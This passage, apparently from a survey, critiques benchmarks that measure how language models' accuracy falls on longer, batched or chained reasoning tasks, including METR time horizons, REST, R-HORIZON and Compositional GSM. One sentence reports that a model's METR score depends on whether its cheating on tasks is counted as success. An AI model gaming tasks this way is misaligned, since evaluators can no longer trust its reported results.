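A direct way to test p^t is to keep the kind of step fixed and vary the number of steps. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with three families of tasks, at ten depths from 5 to 50 steps. In the first family, a model rotates, swaps and shifts the entries of a 3×3 grid. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, ten agents form alliances and rivalries. Each step adds one relationship, and the model must work out all the others that follow from it.

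Five models attempted 40 tasks at each depth in each family, for 6,000 trials. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek chat model. All were old when the paper appeared in June 2026, and Chapra and colleagues had no access to the specialized reasoning models they wanted to include. For each model and family, they fitted one value of p to the results at all ten depths. The table shows the model with the highest p in each family and the horizon calculated from the formula.

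| Task family | Model | Fitted p | 50% horizon | Accuracy at 5 steps | Accuracy at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 9.6 | 65% | 0% |
| Variables | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.987 | 53 | 97.5% | 55% |
| Alliances | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.863 | 4.7 | 35% | 5% |

Chapra and colleagues emphasize that the strongest models had a step accuracy above 0.92 in the first two families, while every model collapsed by five steps in the third. But a step accuracy of 0.93 is not high for long reasoning, because it gives a horizon of fewer than ten steps. Most models' grid results were close to zero at 50 steps.

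The 4.7-step horizon agrees with the formula, since ln(0.5) / ln(0.863) = 4.7. But it is an extrapolation, because the shortest tasks had five steps, and this makes it a weaker measurement than it looks. With p = 0.863, Claude should have solved 48% of the five-step tasks and 23% of the ten-step tasks, but it solved only 35% and 5%. A few successes on much longer tasks raised the fitted value of p. The five-step result alone would give p = 0.81 and a horizon of 3.3 steps.

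The formula fits some of the other results well, especially Claude's on the variables. It doesn't fit the DeepSeek model's results, although Chapra and colleagues say that it fits without exception. On the variables, the DeepSeek model solved 37.5% of tasks at five steps and 52.5% at twenty, but its fitted p of 0.955 predicts 79% and 40%. With 40 trials per depth, each score is uncertain by about 16 points, but the five-step result is much too far below the prediction to be due to chance. *seqBench* (2025), another benchmark that varies logical depth, also reports that accuracy falls exponentially, at a rate that differs between models.

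Chapra and colleagues consider p^t optimistic because one error corrupts all the later steps. This can't be right for a model that doesn't recover from errors. Its run has already failed at the first error, so later errors don't change its success rate, as argued above with conditional probabilities. A better explanation for Claude's shortfall at ten steps in the third family is that the steps get harder as the network of relationships grows.

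Comparing p across families is also risky, because a step in one can involve far more work than a step in another. A low p may just mean that the steps are large. For example, if a model had to check all 45 pairs of ten agents after each new alliance, and checked each pair correctly 99.7% of the time, it would get the whole step right only about 87% of the time.

The benchmark also compared the models' intermediate states with the correct ones. In 14.5% of right answers, the written steps had departed from the correct sequence. In the alliance family, the share was 56% for Claude and 62% for Gemini. The researchers examined 20 such cases from that family and found no valid alternative route to the answer. The model may have corrected its mistake in some cases and been lucky in others, but a grader who checked only the final answer would have counted them all as successful reasoning.

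Chapra and colleagues suggest that a limit in the models' architecture explains the collapse in the third family. One piece of evidence is that Claude solved none of 20 fifteen-step tasks, either with the standard prompt or when told to restate every relationship after each step. However, it solved 20% when the prompt labelled each agent's position. Since the limit changes with the formatting, it is probably not purely architectural. The researchers also say that results from reasoning models could overturn their explanation.

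Reasoning models also fail as depth grows, at least when the input grows too. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim) introduces ProloNg, a benchmark of deductive problems in the logic programming language Prolog. All eight reasoning models tested, from five families, fell to chance level as depth increased, most of them beyond a depth of 10.

ProloNg's hardest case combines a depth of 22 with an input of 62,000 tokens. A model that fails there may have made a mistake in the deduction, or it may have missed a fact it needed among thousands of lines. An evaluator could separate these causes by putting a shallow problem in a long input and a deep problem in a short one. On yes-or-no questions, a model that can't follow the deduction at all still gets about half right by guessing, so its accuracy never falls much below 50%. The usual horizon is therefore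 meaningless unless the evaluator first subtracts the effect of guessing.

### Steps and human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures length in human working time instead of steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, using tools. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person, so it may work for less than two hours.

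METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. This matches the dependence condition for long single-turn tests. But METR's typical long task, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems, tests an agent rather than single-turn reasoning.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

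The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates. In the previous set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that errors in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

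Scoring decisions can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

METR's results also differ in shape from p^t. If a model made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, whatever the rate. METR's original paper found a ratio of about 5, so success falls more gradually with task length than it would at a constant error rate. This is likely because failures cluster on particular tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so tasks of similar length evidently differ a great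 deal in difficulty.

Difficulty also does not rise steadily with the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

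The number of steps a model can complete does not convert to a time horizon at a fixed rate. GPT-5 could do more than 2,000 steps of the running sum in one response, and its time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but neither figure could have been calculated from the other.

A single model's time horizon depends on how the model is allowed to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test in which the model had to answer without writing any reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about a working week reported for agents with tools. The two figures come from different tasks, so their ratio means little. A single response with a long chain of thought falls between these two ways of working, so neither figure gives its horizon.

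## Several independent problems in one prompt

The simplest way to lengthen a response is to put several unrelated problems in one prompt. This doesn't meet the dependence condition, but it tests whether a model can handle several problems in one response and whether work on one interferes with work on the others.

The expected score is easier to calculate for independent problems than for a chain, because a mistake in one problem doesn't make the next answer wrong. If a model solves 80% of problems given one at a time, and the evaluator gives credit for each correct answer, the model should also score 80% when the problems are grouped. Any drop must come from presenting them together.

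### Batch prompting

This format began as a way to save money. Requests often repeat instructions and worked examples before every question, and the user pays for those tokens each time. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) put several questions after a single copy of the instructions. With six questions per prompt, using OpenAI's Codex model cost up to five times less, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The tasks were fairly easy, such as commonsense questions and arithmetic.

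Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, called the format multi-problem prompting and tested it without worked examples. Seven models classified short texts, for instance by whether their tone was positive. They got 75.5% right when given one text at a time and 72.3% right when given groups of up to 100, and their errors showed no clear relation to a text's position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models are competent at solving multiple problems, though the models did worse on prompts that mixed reasoning problems from different sources. Accuracy was also 32 points lower when the models had to list the numbers of all the texts in one category instead of labelling each text.

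People still use batch prompting to cut costs. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), shared instructions made up about 90% of the cost of an elementary maths question sent alone and 53% with eight questions per prompt. Grouping questions severely lowered the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters lost less accuracy.

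### How REST works

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, used the format to make saturated benchmarks difficult again without writing new questions. They take the questions of a benchmark in a fixed order and choose a stress level s, the number of questions per prompt. The first prompt contains questions 1 to s, the second contains questions 2 to s + 1, and so on. When the list runs out, it starts again from question 1. A benchmark of five questions at s = 3 gives these prompts:

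| Prompt | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

There are as many prompts as questions, and each question appears once in every position. The score therefore doesn't depend on which questions come first, but the prompts share questions, so they are not independent samples.

The prompt includes instructions to answer the questions one by one and put each final answer in a box. A program extracts the boxed answers and compares them with the answer key. The score at a given stress level is the share of correct answers, so a response with two of three answers correct earns two thirds of the credit.

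Pan and colleagues then average the scores from four stress levels above 1. The highest level is 12 for GSM8K, a set of elementary word problems; 9 for MATH500 and the 2023 AMC, which contain harder maths problems; and 5 for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, GPQA Diamond and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. This average can hide a steep decline. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B below), a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, has a REST score of 66.8% on MATH500, but it scored 83.7% with three problems per prompt and 49.4% with nine.

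### What REST found

The researchers tested 34 models and allowed the reasoning models up to 32,000 tokens per response. The table shows some of the results. R1-1.5B and R1-32B are versions of R1-7B with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a non-reasoning model.

| Model | Benchmark | One problem per prompt | REST score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 96.2% | 96.2% |
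| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH500 | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| R1-32B | MATH500 | 94.6% | 89.0% |
| R1-7B | MATH500 | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| R1-1.5B | MATH500 | 83.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | 73.0% | 53.9% |

Strong models lost almost no accuracy on GSM8K, even though some prompts contained twelve problems. On the AIME, DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points with only two to five problems per prompt. So the earlier finding that models can solve many problems at once holds for easy problems but not for hard ones. Position also affected accuracy more than in the classification tests, and models were generally less accurate on later questions.

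R1-1.5B scored ten points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on single problems but eleven points lower under REST. Its training to reason at length evidently helped only when the prompt contained a single problem.

### Overthinking as an explanation

Pan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to overthinking, or writing far more reasoning than a problem needs. They argue that a model that overthinks the first problem in a group leaves too little room for the rest. Models overthink single problems too, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that they often reach a correct solution long before they stop.

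On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and other models that did well under REST wrote less about the first question when others followed it, while R1-7B spent a large part of its tokens on that question. Models did better when the easy questions came first, perhaps because a hard first question leads them into a long search.

The other evidence comes from models trained to reason concisely. One of these, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, and R1-1.5B both scored 83.4% on single MATH500 problems. With nine problems per prompt, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max scored 67.1% and R1-1.5B scored 22.4%. Among the 7B models, Efficient-R1-7B scored about five points lower than R1-7B on single problems and almost 17 points higher with nine per prompt.

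But training for brevity didn't help everywhere. On GSM8K, Efficient-R1-7B fell from 88.0% to 80.4% under REST, while R1-7B lost less than half a point. On LiveCodeBench, both fell from about 38% to below 3%. A version of R1-7B built on a Llama model, with no training for brevity, scored 76.5% with nine MATH500 problems, ten points better than Efficient-R1-7B. So overthinking is at most one of several causes.

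The researchers also checked whether models were running out of tokens. They raised the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens for R1-7B and R1-32B, and every score on the five maths benchmarks changed by less than one point. This rules out the token limit as the main cause for these two models. It also weakens the claim that early problems use up the available tokens.

Overthinking could still do harm in other ways. A model stuck in a loop will use up any token budget. Repetition and truncation together accounted for 48.9% of the errors made by Light-R1-7B, another small model. Long reasoning about one problem may also interfere with a model's work on the next. DeepSeek-R1 rarely ran out of tokens but often skipped questions.

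### When grouping helps

Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, got nearly the opposite result. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 prompts containing up to 15 questions from 13 benchmarks. With 15 questions per prompt, o1's average score rose from 75.0% to 77.1%, and its reasoning fell from about 2,900 tokens per question to about 730. Grouping seemed to stop the models from repeatedly checking their answers. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the last letters of five names within a few hundred tokens, then kept rechecking for more than 5,000 until the request timed out without an answer. It solved the same puzzle without trouble when the prompt included other questions.

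The difficulty of the problems explains some of the disagreement with REST. If grouping makes a model reason less about each problem, it should do little harm when the extra reasoning was wasted, and Srivastava and colleagues used no problems from AIME, a difficult math competition. However, both studies used MATH500 and GPQA. On these benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 lost about five points under REST, while Srivastava and colleagues found that o1 gained three with 15 questions per prompt. That gain is weak evidence because they took only 100 questions from each benchmark, and a score near 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points. They also counted responses that ran out of tokens as wrong, which lowered the single-question baseline scores.

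A training experiment gives better evidence that habits matter. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 85.0% of the 2023 AMC problems one at a time and 22.5% in groups of five. They then trained it on prompts with three problems and a shared limit of 5,120 tokens. The training rewarded correct answers in the right format and did not penalize length.

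After training, the model solved 87.5% of the problems when given them one at a time and 50.0% when given them in groups of five. In the groups, it solved more than twice as many problems as before training, while using about 1,000 tokens per problem instead of 4,600, so a shortage of tokens can't have been the original difficulty.

Part of the drop therefore comes from behavior that training can change, though a large drop remained. The result is also less consistent on harder problems. On 2025 AIME problems in groups of five, the model scored 26.7% before training and 16.7% after, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

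### Budgeting tokens

REST doesn't tell models how many tokens they have, so it can't show whether they would divide a known budget well. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths problems. The prompt stated each problem's point value and the total number of reasoning tokens the model could use. The seven models included DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

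Most models worked through the problems roughly in the order of the prompt and almost entirely ignored how many points each was worth. On exams of 20 problems, DeepSeek-V4 Pro did substantial work on only 29% of them and wrote nothing about 61%. When the hardest problems came first and were worth the fewest points, the two V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easiest and most valuable ones came first. When told to plan, the open models that the researchers ran themselves reached more problems (54% instead of 40% on the longest exams), but they still didn't prioritize the valuable ones.

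Fan and colleagues also gave models each problem separately, with an equal share of the exam's token budget. This is a fairer comparison than the one in REST, where a single problem gets the same 32,000 tokens as a whole group. Models scored an average of 2.6 points higher when five problems were given together, but 5.0 points lower when 20 were. When tokens are scarce, putting a few problems together may therefore do no harm, and scores fall when the model never reaches the later problems.

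Budgeting also seems to be a separate skill from solving the problems. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) asked 20 models to decide in advance which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens. They scored each plan by simulation, using records of what the model had solved before and how many tokens it had needed. The models made substantial budgeting errors even when given only problems they had already solved.

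### Many easy items

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) used many more items, up to 2,000 per prompt. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on simple tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They used only items that every model had handled correctly on its own. Scores declined slightly up to about 100 items, then fell sharply, to below 20% for every model at 2,000. Adding irrelevant text that more than doubled the length of each item made little difference, so the number of items mattered more than the length of the prompt.

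This collapse is less surprising given that the model gives one total for the whole list, so a single mistake usually makes the answer wrong. A model that classifies each item with 99.9% accuracy would get through 1,000 items without a mistake only 37% of the time, even if the items didn't interfere with each other. But occasional mistakes can't explain how badly some models did. When the researchers asked for an answer to every item, Grok 4 Fast got an average of 117 items wrong in each run that contained mistakes, compared with between five and six for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

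None of these experiments separates the effect of reading other problems from the effect of solving them. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that could separate the two. The model reads a series of maths problems but answers only one, which the prompt repeats at the end. If accuracy falls, the extra text is the cause, because the model has nothing else to solve.

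### Does a wider spread mean a better test?

Pan and colleagues argue that REST makes old benchmarks better at separating models whose ordinary scores are almost equal. On MATH500, R1-7B and R1-32B are 1.6 points apart on single problems and 22.2 points apart under REST. But a wider spread is useful only if it reflects an ability the evaluator wants to measure, since scoring models on how closely they follow an odd formatting rule would also spread them out.

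For these two models, the wider gap probably reflects a real difference in ability, since R1-32B also leads by 19 points on single problems from the 2024 AIME. The AIME result shows that a harder benchmark can separate the models without grouping problems in one prompt.

Other REST results are difficult to interpret as differences in reasoning ability. AReaL-boba-RL-7B beats OpenThinker2-7B on single AIME 2024 problems, 61.3% to 54.6%, but loses to it on MATH500 under REST, 60.8% to 83.3%. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max scores 73.2% on MATH500 under REST, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, although Gemini solves 97.2% of the problems one at a time and the much smaller model solves 83.4%. With nine problems per prompt, Nemotron-Nano-8B got 82.2% right on MATH500 but only 34.9% on GSM8K, which is much easier. A lack of mathematical ability can't explain that gap, so the cause is more likely the format or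 length of its responses.

The answer-extraction method accounts for a little of the drop. When Pan and colleagues used a language model instead of the usual program to extract answers, R1-7B's score on the 2023 AMC rose from 36.1% to 41.1%. The gap between R1-7B and R1-32B on MATH500 hardly changed, so extraction doesn't explain it, but they checked only these two models.

REST is a reasonable test for someone who plans to send a model many hard questions at once. It is a much weaker measure of reasoning, because one score combines solving problems, dividing effort between them and remembering to answer them all. Reporting skipped questions separately from wrong answers would make the scores easier to interpret. There appear to be no published REST scores for the leading models of late 2026. The results for DeepSeek-V4 come from exams with a tight token budget, so they don't show whether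 newer models' scores would still drop as much with a generous one.

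## Problems linked by their answers

An evaluator can chain separate problems by replacing a number in each one with a value that depends on the previous answer. The prompt then meets the dependence condition without anyone having to write a new problem. *R-HORIZON* (ICLR 2026) applies this method to public maths benchmarks. Other researchers link problems differently, and the type of link affects both the scores and what they mean.

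### Building a chain

The existing problems that go into a chain are called its seed problems. *R-HORIZON* uses a problem as a seed only if its answer is an integer and its text contains at least one integer. A language model then judges whether the problem would be unsolvable without each integer in the text. Of the 500 problems in MATH500, 257 became seeds, as did 28 of the 30 problems in each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

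To link two seeds, a program takes the first problem's answer, a, and an essential number from the second problem, m. It replaces m with a variable:

v = (answer to the first problem) + (m − a)

If the first answer is 12 and the second problem needs 30, the prompt defines v as the first answer plus 18. A model that solves the first problem gets v = 30, which restores the second problem to its original form. The published answer is still correct, so the evaluator doesn't need a new answer key. The same procedure links the second problem to the third, and so on. A short chain might look like this:

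> Problem 1. A baker fills 3 trays with 4 rolls each. How many rolls are there?
>
> Problem 2. Let v be the answer to Problem 1 plus 18. A hall has v rows of 8 seats. How many seats does it have?
>
> Problem 3. Let w be the answer to Problem 2 minus 140. A tank holds w litres, and a pump removes 5 litres a minute. How many minutes does it take to empty the tank?

The table shows what happens if a model makes an error of 1 in the first problem and no other mistakes.

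| | Answer 1 | v | Answer 2 | w | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 30 | 240 | 100 | 20 |
| Error of 1 | 13 | 31 | 248 | 108 | 21.6 |

The links only add or subtract a constant, so they pass the error on unchanged. The second problem multiplies it by 8, and the third divides it by 5. Some problems would eliminate the error. If Problem 3 were to find how many 200-litre barrels are needed to hold w litres, the answer would be one barrel for both the correct and incorrect values of w.

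An odd result can also alert a model to an earlier mistake. In one chain from *R-HORIZON*, the first answer is 809, and the second problem involves a walk whose length in hours is given as the first answer minus 805, or 4. A model that answered 810 to the first problem would use 5 hours instead and get about 235.7 minutes for the second, where the correct answer is 204. AIME answers are always whole numbers, so a model that recognised the second problem as an AIME question could tell that something had gone wrong.

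Only the maths problems have these links. The benchmark's programming problems follow one another without links, because the evaluator has to run a program to get its result. The web-search tasks require tools. Only the maths scores therefore measure how models handle linked problems in a single turn.

### Scores on linked problems

The researchers tested 25 reasoning models and allowed most of them 64,000 tokens per response. The chains contained up to sixteen MATH500 problems or up to five AIME problems, with all-or-nothing scoring. The last column of the table shows the single-problem score raised to the fifth power, which is the expected score if errors are independent and all problems are equally hard.

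| Model | Seed problems | One problem | Five linked problems | Expected for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 24.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 69.2% | 72% |

DeepSeek-R1 here means DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version. Other studies report much lower single-problem scores for the original version, so scores published under the name "DeepSeek-R1" aren't always comparable.

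Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to the expected score on the 2024 problems but got less than half of it on the 2025 problems, although its single-problem scores were almost the same for both years. Memory may explain part of the gap, because the 2024 problems had been public for a year longer and a model that recognises a problem may not need the link. Both sets of chains had the same format and length, so a general inability to handle chains can't explain the gap.

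The small number of seeds is another possible reason. The 30 chains of five problems come from only 28 seeds, so each seed appears in about five chains on average. If a model always failed one particular problem once it contained a variable, that problem alone could make it fail about a sixth of the chains. The researchers ran each AIME chain 32 times, which reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers but doesn't add any problems.

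Larger models generally lost less accuracy. The small model R1-7B fell from 93.6% on single MATH500 problems to zero on chains of sixteen. It would have scored about 35% on those chains if its errors were independent. R1-32B's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points less. There appear to be no published scores on this benchmark for the leading models of late 2026.

The researchers also gave R1-7B groups of MATH500 problems without the links. It scored below the product of its single-problem success rates both with and without the links, but significantly lower with them. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one error already fails the whole group, so an error that spreads down the chain doesn't lower the score further. The links must therefore have caused new errors or made old ones more common.

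### Where the chains break

*R-HORIZON* sorts failures into four types:

- Problem reasoning error. The model makes a mistake while solving one of the problems.
- Dependency reasoning error. The model solves the earlier problems correctly but miscalculates the variable that links them to the next.
- Early stop. The model ends its response after solving only some of the problems.
- Output truncation. The model reaches the token limit.

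Errors in reasoning about the individual problems increased rapidly as chains grew longer. Models also often stopped early. Dependency errors increased too but remained rare, so the arithmetic linking the problems was not the main difficulty.

One response in the paper suggests how a link can make a model fail without causing an arithmetic error. A model that had trained on single problems solved the first problem in the chain about the walk. When it restated the second problem, it left out the walk's duration, which the prompt had given as a variable. It then found that it had too little information, spent about 10,900 tokens on the problem, settled on an answer of 100 and never attempted the fourth problem. A model that had trained on chains solved all four problems in 9,336 tokens. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how common such misreadings are.

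R1-7B's errors typically came 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into a response, and R1-32B's came 8,000 to 10,000 tokens in. These ranges stabilized as the researchers added problems, and the paper interprets them as limits on how far each model can reason. But a model with a constant chance of error per token would also make its first mistake at a steady average position, about 5,000 tokens in if it averaged one serious error per 5,000 tokens. The ranges therefore show how often the models go wrong, but not that reasoning breaks down at a particular length. The models' scores also fell further below the expected scores as the number of problems grew, which is better evidence of a decline.

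Models checked their work more often on longer chains, but mostly within the current problem. In more than half of the MATH500 cases, they never looked back at an earlier problem.

R1-7B, R1-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also spent too many tokens on the early problems. When the researchers put the hard problems first, the two stronger models did better, possibly because the extra tokens then went to the problems that needed them. R1-7B showed no significant benefit. For the unrelated problems in REST, however, Pan and colleagues found that models did better with the easy ones first.

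### Recognising the seed problem

A model can bypass a link such as "the first answer plus 18" if it remembers the published problem. The correct value of v is 30, the number in that problem, so the model can fill it in without solving Problem 1. It can even subtract 18 from 30 to get the answer to Problem 1, which is 12.

The last problem in the chain about the walk depends only weakly on the answer before it. It concerns a 13th root of unity, a number whose thirteenth power is 1. The original problem excludes 1 itself as trivial, and the chain replaces this 1 with the previous answer minus 720. Anyone familiar with such problems would guess the missing number. An earlier error would hardly matter either. If it made the variable 5, the problem would exclude 5, which isn't a root of unity anyway, and the usual calculation would still give the right answer of 321. The check for essential numbers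 did not detect this weak dependence.

If the links worked perfectly, a model would rarely get the last answer right after an earlier mistake. *R-HORIZON* reports that the R1 models often did. They got the last answer right far more often than they got every answer right, and the difference grew with the length of the chain. The researchers suspect contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers were in the models' training data. Weak links like the one above could produce the same pattern.

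*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports direct evidence of contamination in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-7B. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, but none from the 2025 AIME. A link hides only one number, so recognising a linked problem should be easier than completing a truncated one.

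Recognition would tend to raise scores on chains, so it can't explain why they are low. All-or-nothing scoring also limits its benefit, because a model that restores the 30 from memory still has to answer Problem 1 correctly. Its main effect is to turn a chain back into a set of independent problems. An evaluator can check whether a model needs the link by deleting Problem 1, leaving v defined as its unknown answer plus 18, and seeing whether the model still solves Problem 2.

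### Links that change the answer

An evaluator can make memory much less useful by changing the next problem's answer. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) call this substitution chaining. The evaluator puts the previous problem's answer into the next problem as a new number and recalculates the solution. They use the term "transformation chaining" for the method that keeps the next problem's original answer.

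*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) introduces Compositional GSM, a set of 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems linked by substitution. In one pair, the first problem asks how many of the world's 27 remaining unicorns are females in the Scottish Highlands. A third of the unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female, so the answer is 6. The second problem uses that answer as the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches and asks for the size of Timothy's, which is eight times as big, so the final answer is 48.

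The researchers calculated each new answer by changing a number in a code version of the solution and running the code. They kept the new answers close in size to the old ones, so that harder arithmetic would not explain a lower score. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro try the changed problems, and checked by hand any problem where few attempts matched the calculated answer.

Hosseini and colleagues found that most models scored lower on the pairs than the product of their scores on the first and second problems. In the four model families they compared, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive model's, even when the two had similar GSM8K scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved over 80% of the high-school competition problems in the MATH benchmark, but fewer than 60% of these pairs of elementary problems.

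The researchers found that putting the problems together lowered scores in two ways. Some models solved the first problem less often when the second was also in the prompt, typically because they overlooked a detail such as the word "each". Models that solved the first problem also often failed the second. They did so much less when the second problem did not use the first answer, so the dependence itself evidently made the second problem harder. Memory of the published answers was not the main reason for the lower scores, since most models found the changed problems about as easy as the originals when given alone. The models tested were from 2024, before long chains of thought became common, and reasoning models might not have the same trouble with two easy problems.

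Changing the answers can also make memory a disadvantage. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote problems to ask for a different quantity and found that models sometimes still gave the original answer. In one case, the model calculated the correct new answer of −1, concluded that the answer couldn't be negative, and then constructed an argument for the original answer of 20. Models made this mistake more often on older benchmarks such as MATH500 than on the 2025 AIME.

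### Links that choose between facts

*Scheherazade* (Miner, Takashima et al., 2024) links GSM8K problems with conditions. Each condition gives a possible answer to one problem and two versions of a fact in another, one to use if the answer is correct and one to use if it isn't. In one example, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 berries and 67 single berries. If it has exactly 177 berries, Mishka bought two pairs of shorts; otherwise, she bought three. The bush has 187 berries, so she bought three pairs, and the model needs that number to work out how much she spent.

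In a forward chain, the model can solve the problems in the order of the prompt. In a backward chain, each problem needs the result of a later one, so the model has to start at the end. Miner and colleagues tested four models on chains of up to ten problems. They used 1,000 chains for each length and direction, or 200 for the more expensive o1-preview.

| Model | One problem | Two, forward | Ten, forward | Two, backward | Ten, backward |
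|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.6% | 28.0% | 15.6% | 87.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 96.0% | 81.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o did far worse on long backward chains than on long forward ones, while o1-preview did slightly better on the backward ones. Long reasoning probably helped o1-preview find the right order first. The model's inner workings are not public, so this explanation is uncertain.

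Claude's forward scores look suspicious. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 28.0% when the researchers added a single problem, then only to 24.0% at five problems. Errors that accumulate with length would not produce this pattern, and Claude scored 87.9% on backward chains of two problems. One possible cause is the grading program, which checks for the answer to every intermediate problem. A model can sometimes reject a condition without stating that answer, and the program then marks its correct response wrong. Miner and colleagues found that this explained 3.75% of the errors they examined, all of which were by GPT-4o and o1-preview, not Claude.

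Conditions also test whether a model can tell a supposition from a fact, which the original problems don't. Many of the errors came from misunderstanding the prompt. For example, both GPT-4o and o1-preview sometimes took the 17 in a condition such as "if there are 17 ripe oranges" as a fact and adjusted their reasoning to fit it.

A conditional link also carries much less information than a number. A model that counted 186 raspberries instead of 187 would still reject 177 and choose the right fact, so its error would not affect the next problem. A model that guessed would choose correctly about half the time. However, remembering the published problem helps less if the two facts look equally plausible, because the model has to work out which one applies.

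A link could change the structure of the next problem more thoroughly, for example by defining a new symbol that means addition if the previous answer is even and multiplication if it is odd. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) kept the wording and difficulty of GSM8K problems but redefined their operators. The contamination score of one small model, Falcon3-3B-Instruct, fell from 78.1% on the original problems to zero on the new version. This shows that the model had not memorised the new text, though it might still recognise the story.

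### Private and generated problems

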